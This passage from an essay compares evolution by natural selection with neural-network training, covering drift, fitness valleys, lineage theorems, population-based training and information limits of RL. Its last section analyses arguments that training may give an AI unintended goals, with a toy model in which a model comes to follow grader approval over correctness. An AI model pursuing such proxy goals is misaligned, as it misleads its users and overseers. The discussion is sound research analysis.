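A population of 128 with the variable genotype therefore drifts like one of about 102. The variable genotype also has a disadvantage of about V/N, or 0.002. John Gillespie's models from the 1970s, which Manhart and colleagues discuss, include the same penalty for variable numbers of offspring.

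Ferretti and colleagues simulated populations of 128 individuals with eight-site genomes and found that a disadvantage of 0.002 had a large effect, although it is below the drift barrier for a population of that size and should hardly matter. The populations contained many more generalists, which did reasonably well in every environment, than populations that evolved in the average environment. They also contained more genotypes on which mutations had little effect.

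Ferretti and colleagues attribute this to uneven noise. A population dominated by a variable genotype fluctuates strongly and soon changes composition, while one dominated by generalists fluctuates less and tends to stay as it is. The effect requires several nearly equally good states that have low barriers between them and differ greatly in noise. It was strongest at intermediate population sizes.

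They compare the process to training on small batches that each contain only one kind of data. Population size acts somewhat like batch size here, because a larger population samples more environments in each generation and averages out their differences. If the whole population faced one random environment at a time, adding individuals would not reduce this part of the noise.

Flat genotypes became more common because, in the simulated landscape, they also had the least variable fitness; the model's equations do not themselves favor flatness. Ferretti and colleagues also built in a trade-off between high average fitness and reliability. Without it, the fittest genotypes would already have been the best generalists. The simulations show that sampling environments can favor generalists, but how often this happens in nature depends on whether real organisms face a similar trade-off.

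## A population compared with a single training trajectory

Genetic drift moves a population's mean much as batch noise moves a network's parameters, but a population also has members away from its mean, so it can explore several places at once. A single parameter vector cannot. Grimmer argues that this difference is largely in how we describe the two processes, because an asexual population is a collection of lineages that each perform noisy gradient ascent.

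### Splitting at a saddle point

The loss (ab − 1)², from the earlier example of two multiplied weights, is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The point (0, 0), halfway between them, is a saddle point. From there, the loss falls if the two weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient descent goes to (1, 1) if it starts at (0.01, 0.01) and to (−1, −1) if it starts at (−0.01, −0.01).

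A population can move toward both solutions at once. Suppose log fitness is the negative of this loss, there is no mutation, and a large, normally distributed population starts centered at (0, 0) with a variance of 0.01 in every direction. After 25 generations, the variance along the line toward the two solutions has doubled, while the variance at right angles to it has fallen by a third. By generation 100, the population has split into two clusters, around (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7). The mean is still at (0, 0), where hardly any individuals remain, so no single parameter vector can represent the population.

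Separate training runs can diverge in a similar way. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that extremely small disturbances early in training send otherwise identical runs to different minima, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. But each run still ends at only one minimum.

A population split into clusters around two solutions may not keep both. If one cluster is 1% fitter, its share grows from half to 99% in about 460 generations. In a finite population, drift can eliminate one of two equally fit clusters. Large mutations can prevent the split, and *Evolutionary branching via replicator-mutator equations* (2018) gives examples in which fitness has two peaks but the population settles into a single cluster. Both clusters are more likely to last when being rare is an advantage, as in evolutionary branching.

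The variation within a population acts as a preconditioner, determining how strongly the population responds to selection in each direction. But 1,000 individuals can vary in at most 999 independent directions, a tiny fraction of those available to a network with billions of parameters.

### Crossing a fitness valley

Some mutations are harmful alone but useful together. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, such pairs occur in cancers and microbes and have driven pandemic waves. To acquire both mutations, a population has to cross a fitness valley.

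Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long this takes. Suppose a population has N members, each of the two mutations occurs at rate μ, single mutants have a fitness of 1 − δ, and double mutants have a fitness of 1 + s. In a small population, the first mutation usually takes over by chance before the second appears. In a large one, the second mutation usually arises within a small lineage of single mutants that would otherwise have died out. Biologists call this stochastic tunneling, and its expected time is approximately:

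- 1 ÷ (Nμ√(μs)) if δ is much smaller than 2√(μs)
- δ ÷ (Nμ²s) if δ is much larger than 2√(μs)

The square root comes from rare, long-lived lineages. A neutral lineage survives for T generations with probability about 1/T, but if it does, it typically grows to about T members and has about T² opportunities over that time to produce the second mutation.

In a population of N = 100,000, with a mutation rate of μ = one in a million and a fitness advantage of s = 0.01 for the double mutant, it takes about 100,000 generations to acquire both mutations if the first is neutral and 10 million if the first reduces fitness by 1%. If both mutations had to occur in the same birth, it would take about a billion generations.

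These formulas assume asexual reproduction, no reverse mutations, and fewer than one new single mutant per generation. The population must also be large enough for tunneling to be the main route. In the example, that takes a population of about 10,000 for the neutral mutation and 900 for the harmful one. Below that size, crossing can be faster. With the harmful mutation, a population of 200 would cross the valley in about 3.4 million generations, because a slightly harmful mutation can take over such a small population by chance.

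Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, show that dividing a population into small groups can speed up crossing considerably. If migration between the groups is neither too rare nor too frequent, the whole population crosses as quickly as its fastest group. For 500 groups of 200, the formulas of Weissman and colleagues imply a crossing time of about 50,000 generations, compared with 10 million for an undivided population of 100,000.

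SGD can also escape from a minimum, but it has to move its only copy of the parameters across the region of higher loss. The undivided population risks much less because it contains only about ten single mutants at a time, which lower its mean fitness by about one part in a million.

### Competition between lineages

An asexual population has a disadvantage of its own, called clonal interference, in which beneficial mutations in separate lineages compete with each other. Suppose one lineage acquires a mutation that raises fitness by 2%, while an equally large lineage acquires a different one that raises it by 3%. After 1,000 generations, the second lineage outnumbers the first by about 17,000 to 1, and the 2% improvement is almost lost. The population can combine the two only if the first mutation occurs again in the winning lineage.

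One gradient step can improve many parameters of a single network, and the network keeps all the changes. Separate training runs do not share their improvements, so choosing the best run discards the improvements made in the others.

### Grimmer's division into lineages

Grimmer's model describes an asexual population with continuous genotypes, so large that it changes deterministically. In each generation, selection multiplies the amount of each genotype by its fitness, and mutation then adds independent, normally distributed changes with variance μ² to the genotypes. Fitness can change between generations, as the loss changes between training batches, but it cannot depend on which other genotypes are present.

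Under these assumptions, one part of the population has no effect on how many offspring another part leaves. We can therefore divide the population in any way, follow each part separately, and recombine the parts at the end to get exactly the same result as following the whole population. Each generation, a part's weight is multiplied by its mean fitness. If two equally large parts keep mean fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, they make up 60% and 40% of the population after one generation, and 98% and 2% after ten.

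Gradient ascent requires an approximation. Suppose a lineage is normally distributed, with a covariance matrix V so small that log fitness is nearly linear across it. One generation then gives:

new mean = old mean + V × gradient of log fitness

new V = old V + μ²I

I is the identity matrix, so mutation adds the same variance in every direction. If log fitness is −(θ − 3)² and the mean is 1, the formula gives a step of 0.04 when the variance is 0.01, close to the correct 0.039. When the variance is 0.5, it gives a step of 2, twice the correct value. Grimmer also derives a version that includes curvature and matches a damped form of Newton's method.

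Because mutation keeps adding variance, the approximation would eventually fail. Grimmer prevents this by following only a random part of the lineage. For example, we can divide a normal distribution with variance 0.05 into normal groups with variance 0.04, whose means have a variance of 0.01. Following one group at random reduces the variance but shifts the mean by a random amount. The covariance W of this shift equals the reduction in variance, which gives Grimmer's noise relation:

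W = μ²I − (new V − old V)

The noise relation determines how much drift accompanies each change in the learning rate. If μ² is 0.0001, a constant learning rate requires noise with a variance of 0.0001. Lowering the learning rate from 0.010 to 0.009 in one step requires a variance of 0.0011. The learning rate cannot rise by more than 0.0001 per step, because the noise variance W cannot be negative.

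We must also choose the new V before we know which group the random draw will select, so algorithms that adapt their preconditioner to the current gradient must use slightly older gradients instead. With that change and the required noise, Grimmer's framework covers many common training algorithms, including approximations of Newton's method and the natural gradient.

### Drift in a maze

Grimmer illustrates the two views with a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and zero in the walls. One exit leads to a region of higher fitness. A single lineage has no gradient to follow in the corridors, so it can find the exit only by drifting. If we always followed the group at the center of the lineage instead of a random one, the lineage would never move.

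A single lineage needs drift to reach the exit, but the population as a whole does not. Mutation spreads the population steadily along the corridors, selection removes the individuals that enter the walls, and some descendants eventually reach the exit. Wright had argued that a population without drift would be stuck on a plateau, but Grimmer's example shows that this is wrong for a large population with continuing mutation.

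### The change to Adam

To fit Adam into this framework, Grimmer replaces its momentum with extra variance in the direction of past gradients, after rescaling by Adam's preconditioner. Past gradients then amplify current selection but cannot cause movement by themselves.

Suppose the average past gradient is (1, 0), the current gradient is (0, 1), momentum has a weight of 0.9, and both parameters have the same scale. Adam moves in proportion to (0.9, 0.1), mostly in the old direction. Grimmer's version moves in proportion to (0, 0.1), plus noise. If the current gradient equals the average past gradient, the two algorithms take the same step apart from the noise.

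Grimmer tested the modified algorithm on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with two parameters and a narrow, curved ridge. The algorithm climbed the ridge about as well as Adam, while gradient ascent with equal variance in both directions mostly wandered at random. This shows that the modification can work, but not that it would train a large network well.

### What one lineage leaves out

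The theorem recovers the population from a weighted collection of lineages, whereas a single training run provides only one lineage, with no others to weigh it against. Grimmer discusses an extreme case in which each lineage contains only one individual per generation. Each lineage then has zero variance, so it moves at random instead of following a gradient. The theorem still holds, but all the selection happens through the weights. Dividing the population into lineages can therefore be treated as mere bookkeeping only if the weights are kept.

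A single lineage can be a misleading guide to a population, as a biological model shows. *Phase transitions in microbial lineage trees* (Öcal, Ghrabli and Stumpf, 2026) considers bacteria that carry plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome. A dividing cell copies its plasmids and distributes them at random between its two daughters. A cell that inherits none cannot regain them, so if we follow one randomly chosen daughter at every division, we eventually reach a cell without plasmids.

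The population can keep its plasmids indefinitely even though a typical lineage followed forward in time loses them. In one version of the model, having no plasmids lengthens a cell's division time by 5%, and each plasmid a cell carries also lengthens it slightly. If each plasmid adds less than about 0.16%, cells with plasmids outgrow cells without them. The ancestors of living cells then carried an average of at least about 15 plasmids each.

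Levien, GrandPre and Amir (2020), in *A large deviation principle linking lineage statistics to fitness in microbial populations*, estimated a population's growth rate from independent lineages of cells, giving more weight to those that divided more often. Following more lineages improves the estimate, but the number needed for accuracy grows exponentially with how long they are followed. With too few, the estimate misses the contribution of rare, fast-growing lineages. About 120 lineages can be enough over a moderate period, which is close to the size of existing experimental datasets.

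Grimmer's lineages have the same problem. Suppose their accumulated log fitness is normally distributed and its variance grows by 0.01 per generation. After 100 generations, the weighted collection is as informative as an equally weighted one about 37% of its size. After 2,000 generations, that proportion falls to about two billionths, because a few lineages have nearly all the weight. Good optimizers can reduce the problem by leading more lineages to high fitness, but the weights are still necessary.

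The population the theorem recovers is also effectively infinite, and can behave very differently from a finite one. In the harmful valley described above, an infinite population contains double mutants almost immediately, and they become as common as the original type after about 1,900 generations. A population of 100,000 takes about 10 million generations. Drift therefore affects how a real population evolves, and can't be treated only as uncertainty about which lineage we are following.

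The theorem itself fails when fitness depends on the frequency of each type. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. If we run the two types separately, cooperators have three offspring each and defectors have one, so we would predict 75% cooperators after reassembly. When the two types meet at random, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors average 3, so only 33% of the next generation cooperates. The theorem also fails under sexual reproduction, because each offspring belongs to two lineages.

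### Populations of neural networks

Training several networks at once can restore some competition. Population-based training replaces the parameters of weaker networks with those of more successful ones, then randomly changes the copies' training settings, such as the learning rate. This copying acts as a rough version of Grimmer's reweighting, because successful lineages take up more of the population. Random mutation affects only the settings, and gradients still change the parameters.

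Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, compared eight cooperating language models with eight independent ones, using the same amount of compute. They trained the models by reinforcement learning. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, the results for a four-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Average accuracy, tuned settings | Best member, tuned settings | Average accuracy, poor settings |
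|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Copying and mutation | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The best member is the one that scores highest on separate validation problems. With well-tuned settings, the population raised the average but barely improved on the best independent run. With poor settings, independent runs improved at first and then got worse, and copying alone prevented most of that decline. The population's main advantage on this task seems to be that it can abandon failing runs.

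Better settings explain only part of the benefit. On another collection of tasks, Xu and colleagues trained new independent models with settings taken from the final population. These models outperformed the original independent runs but not the population. The evidence is limited because the eight models in a population copy each other, so their results are not independent tests of the method. Frequent copying reduces variety, so Xu and colleagues allowed a model to be replaced only if it was in the bottom quarter and far enough behind the leader.

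Averaging the parameters of several networks can combine what they learned, a little like recombination. But averaging the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the earlier example gives (0, 0), the saddle point, where the loss is 1. Kwok and colleagues used such increases in loss between networks to measure how far training runs had diverged. Since late disturbances cause less divergence, averaging should be less likely to raise the loss when runs share most of their training. Hoy and colleagues' ES-trained and GRPO-trained models started from the same pretrained model, which fits their finding that models with parameters between the two performed well.

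Quality-diversity search deals with the loss of variety more directly. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviors into categories and keeps the best solution found in each. A walking robot with a slow, unusual gait can then survive even if faster robots exist, whereas selection with constant fitnesses would eventually favor the fastest one.

### Which differences remain

A single training run can have a preconditioner as elaborate as a population's covariance matrix, so the matrix alone does not distinguish the two processes. But a single run cannot preserve one solution while testing another, or replace itself with a more successful competitor. Training many networks can provide both abilities, but each network requires its own run, so researchers can train far fewer networks than there are organisms in most natural populations.

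These differences are largest for asexual populations. Recombination lets a sexual population combine improvements from different individuals, as a gradient step combines improvements to different parameters. It can also separate the mutations needed to cross a fitness valley. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a little recombination can speed up crossing by as much as several orders of magnitude, but that recombination slows crossing once its rate exceeds roughly the double mutant's selective advantage. When recombination is frequent and the single mutations are substantially harmful, the expected crossing time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never crosses.

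In these respects, a large sexual population whose genes mix freely resembles a single training run more closely than an asexual population does. But Grimmer's theorem does not apply to the sexual population, and selection still depends on differences among its members.

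## One fitness score compared with a gradient for every parameter

Selection and gradient descent also use different feedback. An organism yields one number, its count of offspring, however many genes it has, while backpropagation computes a separate slope for every parameter. This contrast is accurate for a single organism but misleading for a population, because selection tests each allele in many organisms at once.

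### The cost of a backward pass

At a = 2 and b = 1, the loss (ab − 1)² is 1. A computer finds this by multiplying the two weights to get 2, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. Backpropagation goes through the same steps in reverse. The loss rises by 2 per unit of ab, and ab rises by 1 per unit of a and by 2 per unit of b, so the slopes are 2 × 1 = 2 for a and 2 × 2 = 4 for b. Both calculations use the same first factor, the slope of the loss with respect to ab. In a large network, the slope calculations share nearly all of their work in this way, so finding every slope takes little more computation than finding one.

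*Beyond Backpropagation* (Flügel, Coquelin and colleagues, 2024) states that computing the loss and its full gradient takes at most four times as long as computing the loss alone. In neural networks, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so the two together take about three times as long as the forward pass alone. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this "cheap gradient principle" with changing one parameter at a time. For a billion parameters, that would take a billion and one evaluations of the loss and still give only approximate slopes. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) points out, however, that backpropagation needs more memory because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass.

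### How many copies match one gradient?

The earlier formula for ES noise also gives the number of copies that an evolution strategy needs to come within a given angle of the gradient:

copies needed ≈ number of parameters ÷ tan²(angle)

| Angle to the gradient | Averaging, a million parameters | Averaging, a billion parameters | Best fit, a million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 31,000 | 31 million | 30,000 |
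| 60° | 333,000 | 333 million | 250,000 |
| 45° | 1 million | 1 billion | 500,000 |
| 30° | 3 million | 3 billion | 750,000 |
| 10° | 32 million | 32 billion | 970,000 |

An evolution strategy must evaluate a network with a billion parameters three billion times to get within 30 degrees of the gradient. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient with about as much computation as three evaluations. The formula also assumes that the score is linear and free of noise. For a network with 3.3 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues give a figure of 274,000 copies for a 20% correlation, about twice what the formula predicts.

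Averaging wastes some of the information in the scores. Flügel and colleagues show that, for a network with m parameters, the slopes in m independent directions determine the gradient exactly if we solve for the gradient that best fits them. This method needs m × cos²(angle) directions, as shown in the last column of the table. It helps most at small angles, but the number of directions still grows in proportion to m. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) finds the same proportional growth for every method it considers.

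Knowing how the network is built can reduce the number much further. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) shows that if we perturb the outputs instead of the weights, and use the known inputs to work out the weight changes, the error for a single example depends on the 1,000 outputs. This uses one step of the chain rule from backpropagation. The advantage shrinks if one score covers a whole batch or if we perturb several layers at once.

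A large number of parameters does not always make a problem hard. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of a linear model in which every input appears twice, which doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. The experiments with 30 copies also showed that useful training does not require a small angle.

### How a population scores each gene

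One organism's offspring count cannot show which of its genes helped it reproduce. But other organisms carry the same alleles in different combinations, and an allele whose carriers have more offspring on average becomes more common.

Suppose a population has 10,000 haploid organisms and 1,000 freely recombining loci. Each locus has two alleles, each at 50% frequency, and the better one raises fitness by 1%. In one generation, selection raises the frequency of each better allele by 0.25 percentage points, while drift moves it up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, twice as large. Over 100 generations, however, selection raises the better alleles to an average frequency of about 73%, while drift adds a standard deviation of only about 5 points. Selection makes these changes at all 1,000 loci at the same time, through the same births.

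We can compare this directly with an evolution strategy. With noise twice as large as the signal at every locus, the change in allele frequencies points about 63 degrees away from the change that selection alone would produce. If V is the variance in relative fitness, the general formula for such a population is:

organisms needed ≈ number of variable loci ÷ (V × tan²(angle))

Here V is 0.025, so the population needs 40 times as many organisms as an evolution strategy would need copies. It needs more because luck causes far more of the variation in survival and reproduction than genetic differences do. But only loci that vary count, so a genome with billions of positions can be a much smaller problem than a network with billions of perturbed parameters.

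Recombination makes the averages more informative. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 1% arises in a genome with a rare allele that lowers it by 3%. In an asexual population, every descendant inherits both, and the lineage declines. If the two loci recombine freely, only about 3% of the mutation's copies are still with the harmful allele after five generations. The rest are in genomes without it, where their carriers' success reflects the mutation's own effect. The mutation's average fitness across genetic backgrounds is its payoff in the multiplicative weights update. Closely linked alleles separate slowly, so selection mostly acts on their combined effect.

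### Limits on the rate of adaptation

In 1957, Haldane proposed a limit on the speed of adaptation. He counted the deaths needed to replace one allele with another, beyond those that would occur if everyone already had the better allele. For a haploid population, the total is the population size times ln(1/p), where p is the better allele's starting frequency. If p is one in a million, the total is about 14 times the population size. If such deaths remove 10% of each generation, one replacement takes about 140 generations. For diploids, Haldane estimated that a replacement typically takes about 300 generations. The argument assumes a constant population size and separate deaths for each locus. If one death can remove harmful alleles at many loci, adaptation can be faster.

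In 1961, Kimura expressed the limit in bits of information. A type that rises from one in a million to the whole population gains log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If a population doubles by reproduction each generation and selection then removes half of it, no type can more than double its frequency, so the gain is at most 1 bit per generation. This calculation ignores random genetic drift.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a 1995 result that extends the limit to sexual populations. If each pair has N offspring, the long-term gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Worden measures information in traits, so a population that changes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed gains 1 bit. The model assumes that an organism's genotype determines its chance of reproducing regardless of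 its competitors, and Worden accepts that the original mathematics was not rigorous.

David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and only the fitter half survives. The population gains at most about one good position per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but on the order of √G with recombination.

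Random genomes with 10,000 positions have a mean of 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the fitter half raises the mean by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 positions. Recombination then restores most of the lost variation, so selection can make similar progress in the next generation.

Worden objects that real fitness is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme to work, so fitness should at least be a product. This does not affect MacKay's result, because ranking organisms by a product of positive numbers is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Worden's stronger objection is that many organs work only if all their parts fit together. The value of one position then depends on the others, and recombination can break up good combinations. MacKay also tried fitness functions with interactions between pairs of positions and found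 the same √G result, but pairwise interactions are a mild departure from a sum.

The same arithmetic raises the limit on how much information selection can maintain. If each of G positions mutates with probability μ, mutation spoils about μG good positions per generation, and selection can restore about √G. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* explains that the two balance when G is about 1/μ². For a mutation rate of one in 10,000, that is 100 million positions, whereas the older limit of about 1/μ would allow only 10,000. The online essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for a low limit, but its addendum reports that simulations of a sexual population did not match that limit.

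Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from those that mutation and drift alone would produce. In a population of N organisms:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

C measures the variation in relative fitness. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance of relative fitness. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents. The proof covers the standard models of finite populations, with or without recombination, and allows fitness to depend on frequency.

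This limit is roughly N times higher than the early ones, but a population can approach it only if selection on each locus is weak compared with drift. In the example with 1,000 loci, the limit is about 360 bits per generation, but raising the better alleles from 50% to 73% over 100 generations adds only about 160 bits in total to what we can predict about an organism's genotype. The gain is so small because a 1% advantage is strong compared with drift in a population of 10,000. When selection is strong enough to guarantee that an allele takes over in one generation, the gain falls to 1 bit per unit of C, as in the early limits.

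Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 loci and an advantage of 1% per good allele, slightly below the drift barrier. Each locus held only 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits, and fitness varied very little. By the same measure, MacKay's first-generation gain of 40 good positions amounts to about half a bit, because every position is still close to random. Perfecting all 10,000 positions amounts to 10,000 bits, so MacKay's population still gains far more than 1 bit per generation when averaged over all the generations this takes.

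Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could in principle specify 10% of the human genome in about a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

### Information per episode in reinforcement learning

Training has information limits too, and they don't depend on the number of parameters. All the slopes in a gradient come from the same examples, so adding parameters adds slopes without adding information about the task. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits of new information at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run.

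In reinforcement learning from outcomes, a model writes a whole answer, called an episode, and a grader marks it right or wrong. The grade contains at most 1 bit of information. For a 10,000-token answer, that is 30,000 times less information per token than in pretraining, and for a million-token answer it is 3 million times less. A grade contains a full bit only when the model succeeds 50% of the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a grade contains 0.08 bits on average.

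Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this count to whole training runs. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which provided at most 5.3 million bits.

These small amounts can be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a seven-billion-parameter model by training only 13 numbers, 208 bits in total. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while training on written solutions raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to solving the problem, which a small update has no room to store. The result probably also depends on what the model had already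 learned, and they mention that its pretraining data may have included similar problems.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Rewards provide few bits of information, but those bits are about the task itself, so they can quickly improve a model that already succeeds sometimes. Rewards provide far too few bits to teach a model a language from scratch.

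Comparisons with distillation also suggest that counting bits exaggerates the practical gap. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) gives feedback on every token of the student's own answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites results for Qwen3 in which distillation reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920. This tenfold reduction in GPU-hours is large, but much smaller than the thousands of tokens per answer would suggest, and it requires a teacher that has already been trained. Much of the token-level feedback seems to be redundant or unhelpful. In one experiment in *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small student reached 38.4% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the tokens and 30.2% when trained on all of them.

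### A scarce reward and a missing derivative

A right-or-wrong grade has no useful slope, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the answer unchanged. Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, get around this by differentiating the probability of the answer:

update ∝ reward × gradient of the answer's log probability

Backpropagation computes this gradient exactly for every parameter. Only the reward is scarce.

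The ES formula has the same form, since ε ÷ σ is the gradient of the log probability of drawing a particular copy. But an evolution strategy draws random parameters, so it has to search billions of dimensions, whereas a policy gradient method draws random tokens and uses backpropagation to work out how to change each parameter to make the preferred answers more likely. The noise in the policy gradient comes from the sampled answers, and adding parameters need not increase it.

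The method still has to separate the parts of an answer that mattered from those that didn't, much as selection does with alleles. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem. Half of them use a step that leads to success 75% of the time, and the other half succeed 25% of the time. The expected difference in average reward is 0.5. For an irrelevant word that appears in half of the answers, the expected difference is zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 due to chance. Over many groups, the chance differences average out and only the useful step keeps becoming more likely. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that the credit a token should receive equals the change it makes in the probability of success, and that GRPO can estimate this from group statistics alone.

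| Method | Feedback | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The correct token at every position | Exact, for the loss |
| Policy gradient | One reward per answer | Exact, for the answer's probability |
| Evolution strategy | One score per copy | Estimated from the copies' scores |
| Natural selection | One offspring count per organism | Average effects of alleles, estimated from differences among organisms |

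An uninformative reward and a missing derivative have different remedies. Partial credit or a teacher's comments can make a reward more informative, but an evolution strategy with an exact score would still need a number of copies proportional to its number of parameters. Training fewer parameters can make up for a missing derivative. For the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained, about 39 copies with exact scores would be enough to estimate the gradient's direction to within 30 degrees, but each right-or-wrong grade would still contain at most 1 bit.

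## What the correspondences imply for evolution-based arguments about AI risk

Some writers use human evolution to argue that training may give an AI goals its developers did not intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but people use birth control, and they sweeten food with sucralose, which tastes like sugar without supplying its energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about to be "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

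If selection and gradient descent were the same process, human evolution would look like a direct precedent for AI training. The theorems about the two processes could therefore matter to the argument, but they bear on only one of its premises:

| Premise | Could a formal equivalence support it? |
|---|---|
| Evolution selected humans for reproduction | No, this is a claim about biology |
| People want other things, which now often lead them away from reproduction | No, this is an observation about people |
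| AI training resembles evolution in the respects that caused this mismatch | Partly, if the update rule was one of those respects |
| Developers will not find and fix the resulting problems in time | No, this depends on the developers and the AI |

Without the premise about developers, the argument shows at most that good behavior in training does not guarantee that an AI has the intended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the situation would be different if every problem appeared early and had an easy solution, but they expect some problems to appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built new AIs.

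Even the first premise is open to dispute. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an AI pessimist and an AI optimist, points out that we could also describe humans as selected to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want most of those things, so by this description evolution produced roughly what it selected for. But the same desires now lead to fewer children, and an AI's learned habits could likewise have different effects in new conditions.

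### What a shared gradient leaves open

Sourbut proved that selection with tiny mutations follows the fitness gradient on average, but claims only modest support for the analogy, calling such comparisons loose though not baseless. nostalgebraist doubts that the connection is stronger than "they both do local optimization and involve randomness". Sourbut replies that this description leaves out the systematic movement along the gradient. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* accepts that the two processes differ but says, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw."

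A small example shows how little even an exact correspondence would settle. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs ax + by. x could represent whether an answer is correct, and y whether a grader approves of it. The developers want the output to equal x, but x and y are both 1 in every training example. The loss is therefore (a + b − 1)², and every setting with a + b = 1 gives zero training loss. After training, the model meets a case where x is 1 and y is −1, so the right output is still 1.

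| Process | Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Output in the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 |
| Selection, with four times as much heritable variance in a as in b | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Gradient descent, with some training examples where y is −1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The selection row gives the mean of a large, normally distributed population that has no mutation and whose log fitness is the negative of the loss. This mean follows the Lande equation exactly, but it ends at a different point from gradient descent with the same start and objective. The result depends on the starting point, the preconditioner and the data, and a theorem about the direction of small steps does not determine any of them.

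Real training also has many solutions that score equally well. As shown earlier, the replicator equation preserves the ratios between equally correct answers, while the softmax gradient favors whichever is already most common. Language models trained by evolution strategies and by GRPO can reach similar accuracy on one task and then forget different amounts of it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how the starting point affects training, including "rich-get-richer" effects, in which training amplifies what is already common.

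Genes shape behavior less directly than a network's weights do, so selection and training could follow the same update rule and still differ in which behaviors they can easily produce.

The example also shows why disproving the equivalence would not refute the risk argument. The ambiguity comes from the training data, which contain no case where x and y differ. A search method with different noise, or with no gradient at all, would still have to end somewhere on the line a + b = 1 to reach zero loss. So nostalgebraist's objections can be correct without AI training being any safer. They remove a reason to expect training to repeat what happened in human evolution, but they do not show which solution training will find.

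### Learning within a lifetime

Another objection, from the writer 1a3orn, is that "evolution does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". Hyperparameters are the settings of a learning process. For example, evolution supplied the reward people get from eating ice cream, and they learn to like it through that experience.

Pope goes further and concludes from the same distinction that the mismatch between human desires and reproduction is not evidence about AI. Ancestral and modern people learn from different experiences, so Pope compares them to two training runs on different data, not to one trained system that moved to a new environment. Pope attributes the mismatch to the split between selection and learning within a lifetime, and argues that AI training has no such split.

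We can make the disagreement precise with Bayesian updating. Suppose we give a 30% probability to the hypothesis that optimization generally produces unintended goals. If the mismatch seen in humans had a 90% chance under this hypothesis and only a 30% chance otherwise, observing it would raise the probability to 56%. But if learning within a lifetime made the mismatch 90% likely even if the hypothesis were false, the probability would stay at 30%.

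The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Pope's account is not reassuring. He argued that if human goals depend on the details of each person's learning and experiences, an AI's goals will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. Pope answered that an AI's goals could hardly come from anywhere else, and that developers choose those details.

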